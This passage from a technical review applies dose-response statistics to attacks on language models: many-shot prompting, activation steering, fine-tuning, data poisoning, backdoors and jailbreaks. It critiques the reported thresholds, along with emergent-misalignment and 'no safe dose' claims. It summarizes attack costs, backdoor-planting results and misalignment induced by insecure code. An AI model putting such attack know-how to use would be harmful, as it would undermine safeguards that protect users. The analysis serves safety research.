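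Fan had Llama-3.1-8B play 100 personas and fill in questionnaires. In one condition, the model first wrote about a time when the persona had felt grateful. In another, Fan steered the model toward gratitude instead. On questions that checked whether the model had taken on the intended emotion, steering matched the writing task at a strength of about 2.7. On questions about elevation, a related feeling of moral uplift, steering at a strength of 1.8 gave an average of 3.73 on a seven-point scale, close to the writing task's 3.70, and a strength of 2.5 gave 4.48. The steering strength equivalent to the writing task therefore depends on the question.

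Part of this mismatch comes from skipping the writing task. Without any steering, the model scored 3.51 for elevation when it skipped the task and 3.12 when it wrote about the persona's morning routine. In a second experiment, about feeling a lack of control, even the lowest steering strength had a larger effect than the writing task, so Fan found no equivalent strength.

Fine-tuning and poisoning could be put on the log-odds scale if their only effect were to shift b. The constant a × m + b would then gain another term, and each harmful training example would be equivalent to some number of shots. But training may also change how much a model learns from each shot, as Ackerman and Panickssery's training did. If fine-tuning changes γ or α, it also changes how many shots equal a given amount of steering. Backdoors are harder to place on the scale because they shift the log-odds only when the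 trigger is present.

### Treating fine-tuning and steering as one operation

A different way to compare interventions is to look at what they do inside the model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that fine-tuning and steering can both be written as changes to the same equation. Many steps in a language model multiply an activation h by a matrix of weights W and add a fixed vector, the bias b. With an intervention of strength m, the result is

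(W + m × ΔW) × h + (b + m × Δb)

Steering changes only a layer's bias, so it adds the same vector to every activation. LoRA, a widely used form of fine-tuning, changes only the weights, so its effect depends on the activation it acts on. It builds the weight change ΔW from two much smaller matrices so that there are fewer numbers to train. Ordinary fine-tuning of a layer can change both the weights and the bias.

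Xu and colleagues measure the response on two log-odds scales. For each prompt they prepare a pair of answers, one that shows the target trait and one that shows its opposite, such as a favorable and an unfavorable restaurant review. If P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities the model gives to these answers, then

preference = log(P⁺ / P⁻)

utility = log[(P⁺ + P⁻) / (1 − P⁺ − P⁻)]

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favors, and utility is meant to measure whether it can still do the task. Suppose the positive review has a probability of 6 percent and the negative one 2 percent, which gives a preference of 1.1 and a utility of −2.4. If strong steering lowers the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01 percent, preference rises to 4.5 while utility falls to −4.7. The model now strongly favors the positive review but is much less likely to write either one.

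Under this definition of utility, every other text is a failure, including a good review in different words. A fall in utility could therefore mean that the output has become incoherent or merely that the model now words its reviews differently.

The researchers changed a single layer in each of two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. All three kinds of intervention gave similar curves. Preference rose roughly in a straight line at low strengths and then leveled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Their formula for preference explained more than 95 percent of the variation in most cases. But the formula has nine adjustable constants, so a close fit is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

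The strength m in these experiments multiplies the change produced by fine-tuning, whereas the usual dose is the amount of training. Xu and colleagues trained each intervention once, on a fixed set of examples (500 for the psychopathy questions), and then multiplied the resulting change by different numbers. Training on half as many examples would not generally produce half the change. For example, suppose training moves one parameter from 0 toward a target of 1, and each update closes half of the remaining gap. After four updates, the parameter is at 0.94. Multiplying that change by one half puts it at 0.47, but stopping after two updates leaves it at 0.75. Doubling the change gives 1.88, which further training would never reach.

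In a real model, different examples also push the parameters in different directions, so a shorter run may produce parameters that can't be reached by scaling the longer run's change. To convert the multiplier m into a number of examples, a researcher would have to train a separate model at each dose and compare its behavior with the scaled models' behavior.

The equation doesn't cover many-shot prompting, because examples in a prompt change the activation h that enters the layer and leave W and b alone. Chen and colleagues argue that shots act like temporary fine-tuning, which suggests a link, but it holds only approximately and doesn't provide a way to convert a number of shots into an amount of fine-tuning. Pretraining on poisoned text has no obvious ΔW to multiply. A researcher could subtract the weights of a model trained on clean text, but the result would combine the poison's effect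 with every other difference between the two runs.

### Output divergence as a measure of dose

Every intervention that changes a model's behavior has to change its output probabilities at some point. Researchers often measure such a change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the altered probabilities q of the possible next tokens with the original ones p:

KL = sum of q × log(q / p)

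A measure of how much the model has changed looks promising as a common unit of dose because it doesn't depend on how the experimenter produced the change. It is zero if nothing has changed.

For steering, it would also correct for differences between vectors of the same length. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that steering with strength α along a direction v changes the output by about

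KL ≈ ½ × α² × vᵀGv

where the matrix G describes how sensitive the rest of the model is to each direction. They checked this in four models with 64 random directions and strengths from 0.3 to 128, and the predictions closely matched the measured divergence. Sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, around 1 percent of those available. Most random vectors therefore have little effect on the output, even if they are as long as a steering vector that changes it greatly.

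Divergence is problematic as a measure of dose because it is a result of the intervention. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which studies whether models can report changes to their own computation, raises this point. The experimenter sets the steering strength before the model runs, but the divergence also depends on the prompt. If researchers grouped their results by divergence, the groups could differ in the kinds of prompts as well as in the treatment.

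The problem is clearest for a question with only two possible answers. If an intervention raises the probability of the unwanted answer from 1 percent to 50 percent, the divergence is 1.61, whether the intervention was shots, steering, fine-tuning or poisoning. With divergence as the dose, all four would have the same curve and the same EC50, because divergence is just the response in another unit.

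Pharmacologists sometimes plot a drug's effect against its concentration in the blood, which is also a result of the dose. But the concentration is an intermediate step that they can measure separately from the effect. Divergence in the answers being tested can't be measured separately, because it includes the effect itself.

Measuring divergence on unrelated text would avoid this circularity, but the resulting scale would measure side effects. A well-hidden backdoor hardly changes a model's output on ordinary text, so its dose would be close to zero even if it worked every time the trigger appeared. Equal divergence also doesn't mean that two interventions change the model in the same direction. Shafran and Geva found that the same steering direction could promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another.

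Divergence is more useful for matching controls to a steering vector, as Raj did and Ferrara recommends. Steering strength is still the dose, and matching on divergence makes the comparison with the controls fair.

### What an attack costs

The resources an attacker uses offer a more practical scale, since poisoning, fine-tuning and prompting all take some combination of money, computing power and time. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures attacks in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Processing text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

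By this rule, processing an attack prompt of 70,000 tokens takes about 1.1 quadrillion operations on a model with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the same model for five passes over 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 12 quadrillion, roughly as much as 11 such prompts. These figures leave out some of the extra computation that very long prompts require. Fine-tuning is done once, but the long prompt must be processed with every request unless the provider can reuse its earlier computation. Which attack takes less computation therefore depends on how many requests the attacker wants to make.

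Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt attack on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, allowing up to ten attempts per request. For each attack, they report the average number of operations used by the time it had succeeded on half of the requests. The table gives this figure in trillions for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
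| Ready-made prompt templates | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| Optimizing a string of characters | 20.0 | 399.7 |

The optimized string takes 2.4 times as much compute as the templates on the smaller model and 17.5 times as much on the larger one. Neither ratio can be used to convert between the two attacks in general. The compute needed for the optimized string rises 20-fold from the smaller model to the larger, mostly because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much compute. A model can therefore look more robust on this scale just because it takes more compute to run.

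The compute figures also depend partly on the response, because an attack stops as soon as it succeeds. The average therefore includes few operations for easy requests and many for hard ones. The experimenter sets the maximum number of attempts beforehand, but not the compute used.

The same scale can include the computing power used for defense. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models as classifiers, for example to recognize spam, and then trained them further on attacks that had fooled them. On the spam task, they measured how much computing power an attacker needed for a 2 percent success rate as the defender used more. When they plotted the attacker's computing power against the defender's on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. A slope of 0.5 would mean that when the defender uses four times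 as much computing power, the attacker needs only twice as much. Larger models reduced the attacker's advantage, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually take less computing power than attack if this trend continues.

In a later analysis of the same spam experiments, whether larger models needed more or less training to defend depended on the unit. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) calculates how much training it took to bring attack success down to 10 percent or less. The number of training examples needed fell with model size to the power of −0.42, while the computing power needed rose with model size to the power of 0.60. A model ten times larger therefore needed about 60 percent fewer examples but four times as much computing power. As a share of the computing power used in its original training, however, the larger model needed less.

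Breaking the most heavily protected models may mainly take skilled people's time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later model. A universal jailbreak is a technique that overrides safeguards across many harmful requests. Computer Weekly reports that the time to find universal jailbreaks rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute still found one in every system it tested.

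The hours experts spend searching for a universal jailbreak are closer to a measure of the effort needed to discover an attack than to a dose, because others can copy the jailbreak in seconds once someone has found it. The time needed also depends on the experts' skill and tools. Comparing two models gives only one point for each, which is not enough to draw a dose-response curve for either.

Computing power is a poor measure of dose for steering. Multiplying a vector by 10 takes no more computing power than multiplying it by 1, so the measure stays the same across the whole range from no effect to collapse. In pretraining attacks, the developer pays for the training, and the attacker's effort depends on how hard it is to get documents into the training text.

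| Scale | Poisoning | Fine-tuning | Shots | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Possible, but no tested formula | Possible, but no tested formula | Yes | Yes, within a limited range |
| Change to one layer | No | Only for multiples of a finished change | No | Yes |
| Output divergence | As an effect, with the trigger present | As an effect | As an effect | As an effect |
| Attacker's cost | Mostly the cost of placing documents | Yes | Yes | No, because cost doesn't rise with strength |

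### Testing whether two interventions add up

Pharmacologists can test whether two drugs add up even if their doses have no common unit. Under Loewe additivity, named after the pharmacologist Siegfried Loewe, they express each dose as a fraction of the amount that would produce the effect alone. If D₁ and D₂ are those amounts, and d₁ and d₂ are the doses that produce the same effect together, the drugs are additive when

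d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ = 1

A total below 1 indicates synergy, because the combination needs less than expected, and a total above 1 indicates antagonism. A drug combined with itself should count as additive, because half the necessary dose from one bottle and half from another should have the full effect.

In the invented case of shots and steering, reaching even odds takes 36 shots alone, a steering strength of 3 alone, or 16 shots with a strength of 1. The formula for this case contains no interaction, so the two effects add exactly in log-odds. The total for the combination is nevertheless 16/36 + 1/3 = 0.78, which would indicate synergy. The total is below 1 because early shots add more log-odds than later ones. The first 16 provide four of the six units needed, and the next 20 provide only two. If every shot added the same amount, the total would be exactly 1.

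Bliss independence, named after the same Bliss who introduced probits, asks whether each intervention succeeds independently of the other. If they have success rates p₁ and p₂ alone, the expected rate for the combination is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

In the invented case, 16 shots alone succeed 12 percent of the time, and a steering strength of 1 alone succeeds 2 percent. Bliss independence predicts about 13 percent for the combination, but the formula gives 50 percent. The same data therefore show no interaction in log-odds, moderate synergy by Loewe's rule and strong synergy by Bliss's. Researchers who report that two attacks "reinforce each other" need to say which rule they used.

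The rules also require different data. Loewe additivity requires a full curve for each intervention alone, on the same model and with the same endpoint, and both interventions must be able to reach the chosen effect. Bliss independence requires only the success rates at the doses tested, but it assumes that prompts vulnerable to one intervention are no more likely than others to be vulnerable to the second. If two attacks each succeed on 30 percent of prompts, Bliss independence predicts a combined success rate of 51 percent. If both succeed on exactly the same prompts, the combination may reach only 30 percent, even though neither attack weakens the other.

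Bigelow and colleagues' grid of shots and steering strengths contains the kind of data both tests need. Adding fine-tuning would require several training runs at each dose, so six doses with three runs each would produce 18 models. Researchers could then test each model with every combination of shots and steering. They would also have to decide whether to keep the original steering vector or extract a new one from each fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning may change the direction that corresponds to the behavior.

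The order of doses matters when poisoning is combined with fine-tuning, just as it matters whether clean examples follow the poison or are mixed with it. Neither Loewe's formula nor Bliss's includes order, so researchers would have to test each sequence as a separate combination.

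## Are the reported thresholds real?

Researchers often sum up a dose-response experiment in one number, such as 250 poisoned documents, and call it a threshold. The word can mean three different things.

A crossing point is the dose at which a curve reaches a level the researcher chose, such as a 50 percent success rate. Even a smooth curve has a crossing point for every level it reaches, so the dose depends on the level chosen. A detection limit is the lowest dose at which a study could tell the effect from no effect, and it falls when researchers run a larger or more sensitive test. A jump is a dose at which the behavior changes abruptly, so that doses just below and just above it give very different responses. Its location doesn't depend on the level researchers choose or the number of prompts they use.

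| Reported threshold | Where the number comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 250 documents for gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | Crossing point, known only within an interval |
| 750 examples for a hidden command (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Success on 90 percent of triggered requests | Crossing point |
| Shots and steering strength for even odds (Bigelow and colleagues) | Probability of 50 percent | Crossing point on a curve their formula assumes is smooth |
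| 25 percent wrong health advice (Wang and colleagues) | Visible misalignment on 44 questions | Detection limit |
| 90 percent harmful advice, with reasoning on (Kaplan) | First measurable shift | Detection limit |
| 10,000 updates against filtered models (O'Brien and colleagues) | Highest dose tested | None of these, only a lower bound |

None of these experiments demonstrated a jump, although some of the doses may lie near one.

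A curve also has a single threshold only if it crosses the chosen line once. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model on 30,000 number lists and varied the share that came from the German-speaking copy. When a prompt mentioned Michael, the fine-tuned model answered in German 0 percent of the time if none of the lists came from the copy, 58.7 percent if 30 percent did, and 0 percent if all of them did. This curve would cross a line at 50 percent twice, once rising and once falling.

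There was also no fixed threshold for the number of poisoned lists. Training on 5,000 of them alone never produced German, and training on 100,000 alone produced it in at most 4 percent of answers. The same 5,000 mixed with 100,000 ordinary lists produced it in 72 percent. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the ordinary lists to associate German with the name rather than the task. In the earlier poisoning experiments, by contrast, the amount of clean data made little difference.

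### Too few trials, too few doses

If an attack fails in all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3 percent, because at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of 100 failures in a row. For n failures in n independent attempts, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and is roughly 3/n. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

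Limits like this can make a smooth curve appear to have a threshold. Suppose the success rate rises from 0 to 1 as the number of fine-tuning examples increases, with an EC50 of 100 examples and a Hill coefficient of 2. The table gives the lowest dose at which a tester has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

| Attempts at each dose | True success rate at that dose | Apparent threshold |
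|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 40 examples |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17 examples |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5 examples |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2 examples |

In poisoning and fine-tuning studies, the number of training runs also limits how precisely a threshold can be estimated. If three runs at the same dose all fail to shift the model's behavior, the true success rate could still be as high as 63 percent, no matter how many prompts researchers test on each model.

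When a behavior also occurs without the intervention, researchers have to detect a difference between two rates or scores. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They scored 720 answers from each model for alignment on a scale of 0 to 10, and counted a model as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly lower than the secure one. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard in both of their runs. The researchers take this as a sign that emergent misalignment requires a minimum model size.

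Significance and size of effect didn't always agree, however. A gap of 0.99 points in one run of Llama-3.1-70B did not count, and neither did a gap of 1.34 in a DeepSeek model, but gaps of 1.00 and 1.02 in two Qwen models did. The supposed minimum size may therefore partly reflect how noisy each model's scores were. It also didn't hold for other training data, since all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned by the same test. (That advice is closer in subject to the test questions, many of which concern safety and harm.)

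The spacing between doses matters as much as the number of trials. A success rate that rises from 5 percent at 100 documents to 95 percent at 250 looks like a jump, but a smooth logistic curve with a Hill coefficient of about 6.4 passes through the same two points. On that curve, the success rate would be 42 percent at 150 documents and 82 percent at 200.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* claims a threshold based on a coarse grid of doses. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data about code, finance, health and law, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent was correct. They report a "clear threshold" at 50 percent correct data, above which performance and alignment reliably recover. With these five doses, a sudden change could have happened anywhere between 25 and 50 percent. Their own description also doesn't fit a threshold at 50 percent very well, since performance in finance,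 health and law rose most steeply between 10 and 25 percent and then leveled off. They also contradict themselves about small amounts of bad data, calling the effect of 10 to 25 percent incorrect data insignificant in the results section but saying in the discussion that it increased dangerous and misaligned answers tenfold.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Even with many doses and trials, the scoring rule can make a gradual change look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about claims that language models suddenly acquire abilities such as arithmetic once they reach a certain size. The dose there is the number of parameters, but the argument applies to other doses too.

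Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, then

success rate = p^L

In an invented example, an attacker plants a 20-token command, and each doubling of the dose halves the chance that the model gets a token wrong.

| Poisoned examples | Chance that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole command right |
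|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 200 | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 400 | 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 800 | 97.5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1,600 | 98.75% | 0.25 | 78% |

Someone who checked only whole commands would probably conclude that the model learns nothing from the first 50 examples, although by then it already gets most tokens right. The threshold also depends on the length of the answer. A one-token reply would reach 90 percent success at 200 examples, while the 20-token command would need about 3,800. This may partly explain why the exact command in *SilentCall* took so many more examples to plant than the single word "Sure".

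A cut-off on a graded score can have an even stronger effect. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale and a test records only whether it exceeds a fixed value. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 while the score barely changes. Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100. If every answer's score fell gradually from 35 to 25, the misalignment rate would go from 0 to 100 percent as the scores passed 30. Real answers have different scores, so the rate changes less abruptly.

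Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3. The ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when answers had to be exactly right, but performance improved smoothly with size when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same answers. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model gave exactly right answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed sudden abilities. The researchers also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable measure.

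Partial credit isn't always the better measure, though. A sum with one wrong digit can be off by thousands, and a command with one wrong character may not run. For someone worried about the damage, the right-hand column of the table is the relevant one. Success in that column still rises over a 16-fold range of doses, from 1.2 to 78 percent, rather than in a single jump.

Other researchers have found turning points that remain when the scoring is continuous. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four of 12 test sets, covering exams and math word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exam sets, the turning point remained when the researchers measured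 the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers. Performance climbed gradually past that point, so the turning point was a change in the curve's slope rather than a jump in its level.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues that the jumps are real because several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. This makes a scoring artifact less likely, but the measures all describe the same model, so they would tend to move together anyway.

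### Jumps that disappear in the average

Averaging can make real jumps look smooth. Suppose a model learns a backdoor either completely or not at all, and the number of examples it takes varies between training runs. The backdoor's average success rate over many runs then follows a smooth S-curve, as the death rate did in Trevan's experiments, even though each mouse either lived or died.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a pattern by repeating the training 80 times at each dose. They reset the last layers of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values and trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the data, most runs scored near zero because the model had not learned the answer format. At 10 percent, the runs split into two groups, one still near zero and the other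 at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. With larger shares, all 80 runs scored around or above 25 percent. The runs at the 10 percent dose also formed two groups when the researchers measured error on a continuous scale, so the scoring rule had not created the split.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers, with 200 runs at each model size. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, but the most common result jumped. Researchers who train only one model at each dose will often get something close to the most common result, so they may report a sharp threshold whose position depends partly on luck.

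One change in these experiments was abrupt even across all 200 runs. The smallest models never learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data, but at a certain size a group of highly successful runs appeared. That size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

### Evidence for a jump

Two separate groups among repeated runs are good evidence that individual runs change abruptly. But success rates can bunch near 0 and 100 percent even when the runs form a single group, because large differences in log-odds barely change the success rate there. If the log-odds of success varied between runs along a single bell curve, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5, more than half of the runs would have success rates below 5 or above 95 percent. Researchers therefore need many runs, and they need to look for groups in the log-odds or another continuous measure,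 as Zhao and colleagues did. The four runs in *SilentCall* that differed only in their random seed are too few to show groups.

Researchers can also check for a real jump by testing more closely spaced doses. On the smooth curve described earlier, the success rate rises by 90 percentage points between 100 and 250 documents. If researchers tested every 50 documents, the largest increase between neighboring doses would be 40 points, and if they tested every 25, it would be 24. If the jump were real, one increase would stay large no matter how close together the doses were.

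The response may also depend on whether the dose is rising or falling. If a model becomes misaligned at one dose as the dose rises but recovers only at a much lower dose as it falls, it probably has two stable states in the range between. Separate steering runs can't show this because each run starts afresh. Fine-tuning can show it, but each update starts from the result of the one before, so some dependence on order is normal even without a jump in behavior.

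Rao and colleagues tested for dependence on direction by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. The second round of risky advice had little effect, which suggested that direction mattered a great deal, but this result depended on a difference in answer length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again, so the original result is not evidence of two stable states. The apparent rapid recovery of misaligned models in the same study also depended on the length difference.

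### Transitions during training

Researchers can also look for a sudden change in behavior as the number of updates grows during a single fine-tuning run. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment*, separated the change in a model's behavior into parts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of the paper, the loss of alignment made up only about 3 percent of the total change and came last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. An abrupt change in overall behavior during training could therefore be mostly a change in style.

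Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that misalignment from insecure code came late. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed close to that of the comparison model for the first 8 of 40 updates and then fell sharply. By then, the model had already learned 93 percent of the insecure coding skill. They call the last checkpoint without significant misalignment the "safe step" and recommend stopping there. The safe step depends on how much misalignment the test can detect, so a larger test might well find misalignment earlier. For Qwen3-235B, the safe step was 24 updates in one run and 12 in the other.

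The timing also depended on the behavior and the training data. Models trained on medical advice became misaligned much earlier, and none could learn 90 percent of the task without becoming misaligned. In two runs on insecure code, the model became less truthful almost from the start, before it had learned much of the coding task.

A sudden change inside the model could be stronger evidence of a transition than a change in its answers. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported such a change in a model with very few trainable parameters. Rao and colleagues repeated their measurement, which compares the direction those parameters move over five updates with their direction over the next five. They found a sharp turn around update 200 during the first round of risky advice. It didn't match any change in the misalignment rate, although the rates they compared it with came from a different fine-tuning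 setup. In later rounds, the direction went back and forth without a clear turning point. These results cover one model, but suggest that the internal transition is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

### The "no safe dose" claim

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) concluded from a statistical test that there is no threshold. Fukui simulated groups of ten agents in a residential facility where an authority figure becomes increasingly coercive. The dose was the share of agents with an added instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. In a first experiment, a higher share reduced an index of "collective pathology" in English but increased it in Japanese, an effect Fukui calls alignment backfire.

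The test for a threshold came from a second experiment, with 1,174 simulations in 16 languages and shares of 0, 30, 50, 70 and 100 percent. Fukui compared a straight line with a line that may bend at a dose k:

response = β₀ + β₁ × d + β₂ × max(0, d − k)

Here d is the dose and β₂ is the change in slope at k, which Fukui fixed at 50 percent. Since an extra constant always improves the fit at least slightly, he compared the two with the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

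AIC = 2 × (number of constants) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

The log-likelihood measures how well a curve fits, and a lower AIC is better. Fukui had decided in advance to accept the bend only if it lowered the AIC by more than 2. The bend lowered the AIC by 1.5 for collective pathology and raised it by 1.9 for "dissociation", an index meant to capture agents who speak up against harm but go along with it. He wrote, "There is no safe dose," and concluded that dissociation grows in proportion to the dose.

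Adding a bend hardly improved the fit for dissociation. For collective pathology, the improvement was about equivalent to a p-value of 0.06 in a conventional test, which is weak evidence for a bend. Failing to meet a preset standard doesn't show that an effect is absent. To show absence, Fukui would have had to demonstrate that the data rule out any bend large enough to matter.

The test was also designed to find a bend at 50 percent, so it could easily miss one at 20 or 90 percent. It had no term for a jump, which researchers could add as a constant that applies only to doses above k. If they don't know where to look, they can try several values of k, as long as they correct for the number of attempts. Even a clear bend would not prove a threshold, because a bent line also fits an ordinary S-curve better than a straight line does. The bent line would also have to fit the data better than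 a smooth curve.

Pooling the languages made a threshold harder to find. The pathology index fell with the dose in eight languages and rose or barely changed in the other eight, so bends in opposite directions could cancel out. Dissociation rose in 15 of the 16, but if it jumped at a different dose in each language, the average would still look smooth.

A claim about safe doses depends mostly on results at small doses, and the second experiment tested nothing between 0 and 30 percent. The first experiment did test 20 percent, and it ran 15 simulations per dose in each language. In English, the pathology index fell by 0.95 between 0 and 20 percent, by 0.22 between 20 and 50, by 0.49 between 50 and 80, and by 0.83 between 80 and 100. Results at the same dose varied so much that the differences between these drops could be due to chance.

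The dissociation index is also a problem for the claim. It adds the standardized rates of protective speech and internal monologue and subtracts the standardized rate of sexual content. The instruction tells agents to protect others and refuse to take part in exploitation. If agents simply followed it, producing more protective speech and less sexual content without changing the amount of monologue, the index would rise at every dose.

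## Could a threshold serve as a safety limit?

Regulators use dose-response curves to set limits on pesticides, food contaminants and radiation. A developer could use the same methods to limit poisoned documents or shots. But in both fields, a limit usually has to be far below the doses at which experiments show an effect, and the curve there is mostly guesswork.

### From the no-effect level to the benchmark dose

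The older method starts from the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, the highest dose in a study at which researchers found no evidence of harm. Regulators divide it by uncertainty factors. For an animal study they usually divide by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 in case some people are more sensitive than others. A NOAEL of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight per day would then give a limit of 0.5 mg per kilogram per day.

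The dose at a NOAEL may well have effects that the study was too small to detect. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in its *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2022), estimates that the effect at a NOAEL averages close to 10 percent for all-or-nothing responses. Smaller studies miss more effects, so they tend to give higher NOAELs. *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), from the UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT), notes that this gives companies a reason to avoid large, well-designed studies.

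Some figures in alignment research have the same weakness. Souly and colleagues trained 24 models with 100 poisoned documents each. Even if the backdoor failed in all 24, its true chance of success at that dose could be as high as 12 percent. When a study finds no effect at any dose, its highest dose becomes the NOAEL, as with O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 fine-tuning updates.

EFSA now prefers the benchmark dose, or BMD. The assessor chooses a small change from the background response, fits a curve to all the data, and reads off the dose that produces that change. To be cautious, the assessor normally bases the limit on the lower end of the estimate's 90 percent interval, called the BMDL. EFSA recommends averaging over a set of standard curves so the interval also reflects doubt about which curve is right. The uncertainty factors are the same as for a NOAEL.

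Suppose harmful answers rise from 0 to 100 percent with the number of fine-tuning examples, with an EC50 of 100 and a Hill coefficient of 2. The benchmark dose for a 10 percent response is then 33 examples. If a small experiment gives an interval of 15 to 60 for that dose, the BMDL is the lower end, 15. A larger experiment might narrow the interval to between 28 and 39, which would raise the BMDL to 28. Better data therefore tends to raise a limit based on the BMDL, whereas it tends to lower one based on a NOAEL.

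The benchmark dose has other advantages. It can fall between the doses tested, while a NOAEL has to be one of them. And because it always refers to a stated size of effect, toxicologists can use it to compare the potency of different substances. COT reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shares EFSA's preference, although on an archived page, *Benchmark Dose Software*, the EPA expects some assessments to still need NOAELs.

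EFSA considers the method general enough to use in other fields, provided that the response keeps moving in one direction as the dose rises. Strong steering breaks that condition, so an assessor would have to exclude the strengths at which the output collapses.

### The straight line for radiation

Some effects of radiation appear only above a certain dose, and regulators can set a limit safely below it. For cancer, they use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the added risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero:

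added risk = k × dose

On this assumption every dose carries some risk. A regulator can still set a limit without a threshold, but has to decide how much risk is acceptable. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its rules in 1991, it chose a limit for workers at which their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in other industries, according to its proposed rule *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

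The direct evidence that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose ends well above the doses that matter most. In atomic bomb survivors, the relationship holds down to about 10,000 millirem (mrem, a unit of radiation dose), but below that, chance variation in ordinary cancer rates increasingly hides any effect. The limit for the public is 100 mrem a year above background. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) reports the NRC's calculation that receiving this dose every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 to 20.35 percent. A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference would have to follow about 200,000 exposed people, and as many unexposed people, until they died. At a tenth of the dose, it would need a hundred times as many.

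Critics of the model point out that cells repair damaged DNA, and some argue that small doses are even beneficial. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions that claimed such a benefit, finding no compelling evidence for it. An executive order of May 2025 described the linear model as "flawed" and required the NRC to reconsider it. In July 2026 the agency proposed to keep the model because it had found no alternative with enough scientific support. It also cited a 2020 analysis, according to which any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1,000 mrem, a fifth of what workers may receive in a year. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP) reaffirmed the model in 2018 after reviewing 29 epidemiological studies, although it treats 1 mrem a year as negligible.

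The larger change in the proposal concerns doses below the limit. At the time, operators also had to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC wanted to replace this principle with fixed steps. Operators would not have to reduce public exposure further if it was below 25 mrem a year, and between 25 and 100 mrem they could weigh the cost of reducing it against the benefit. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, told Pappas that under ALARA people had driven doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost." According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory had gone further and recommended raising the dose limits as well.

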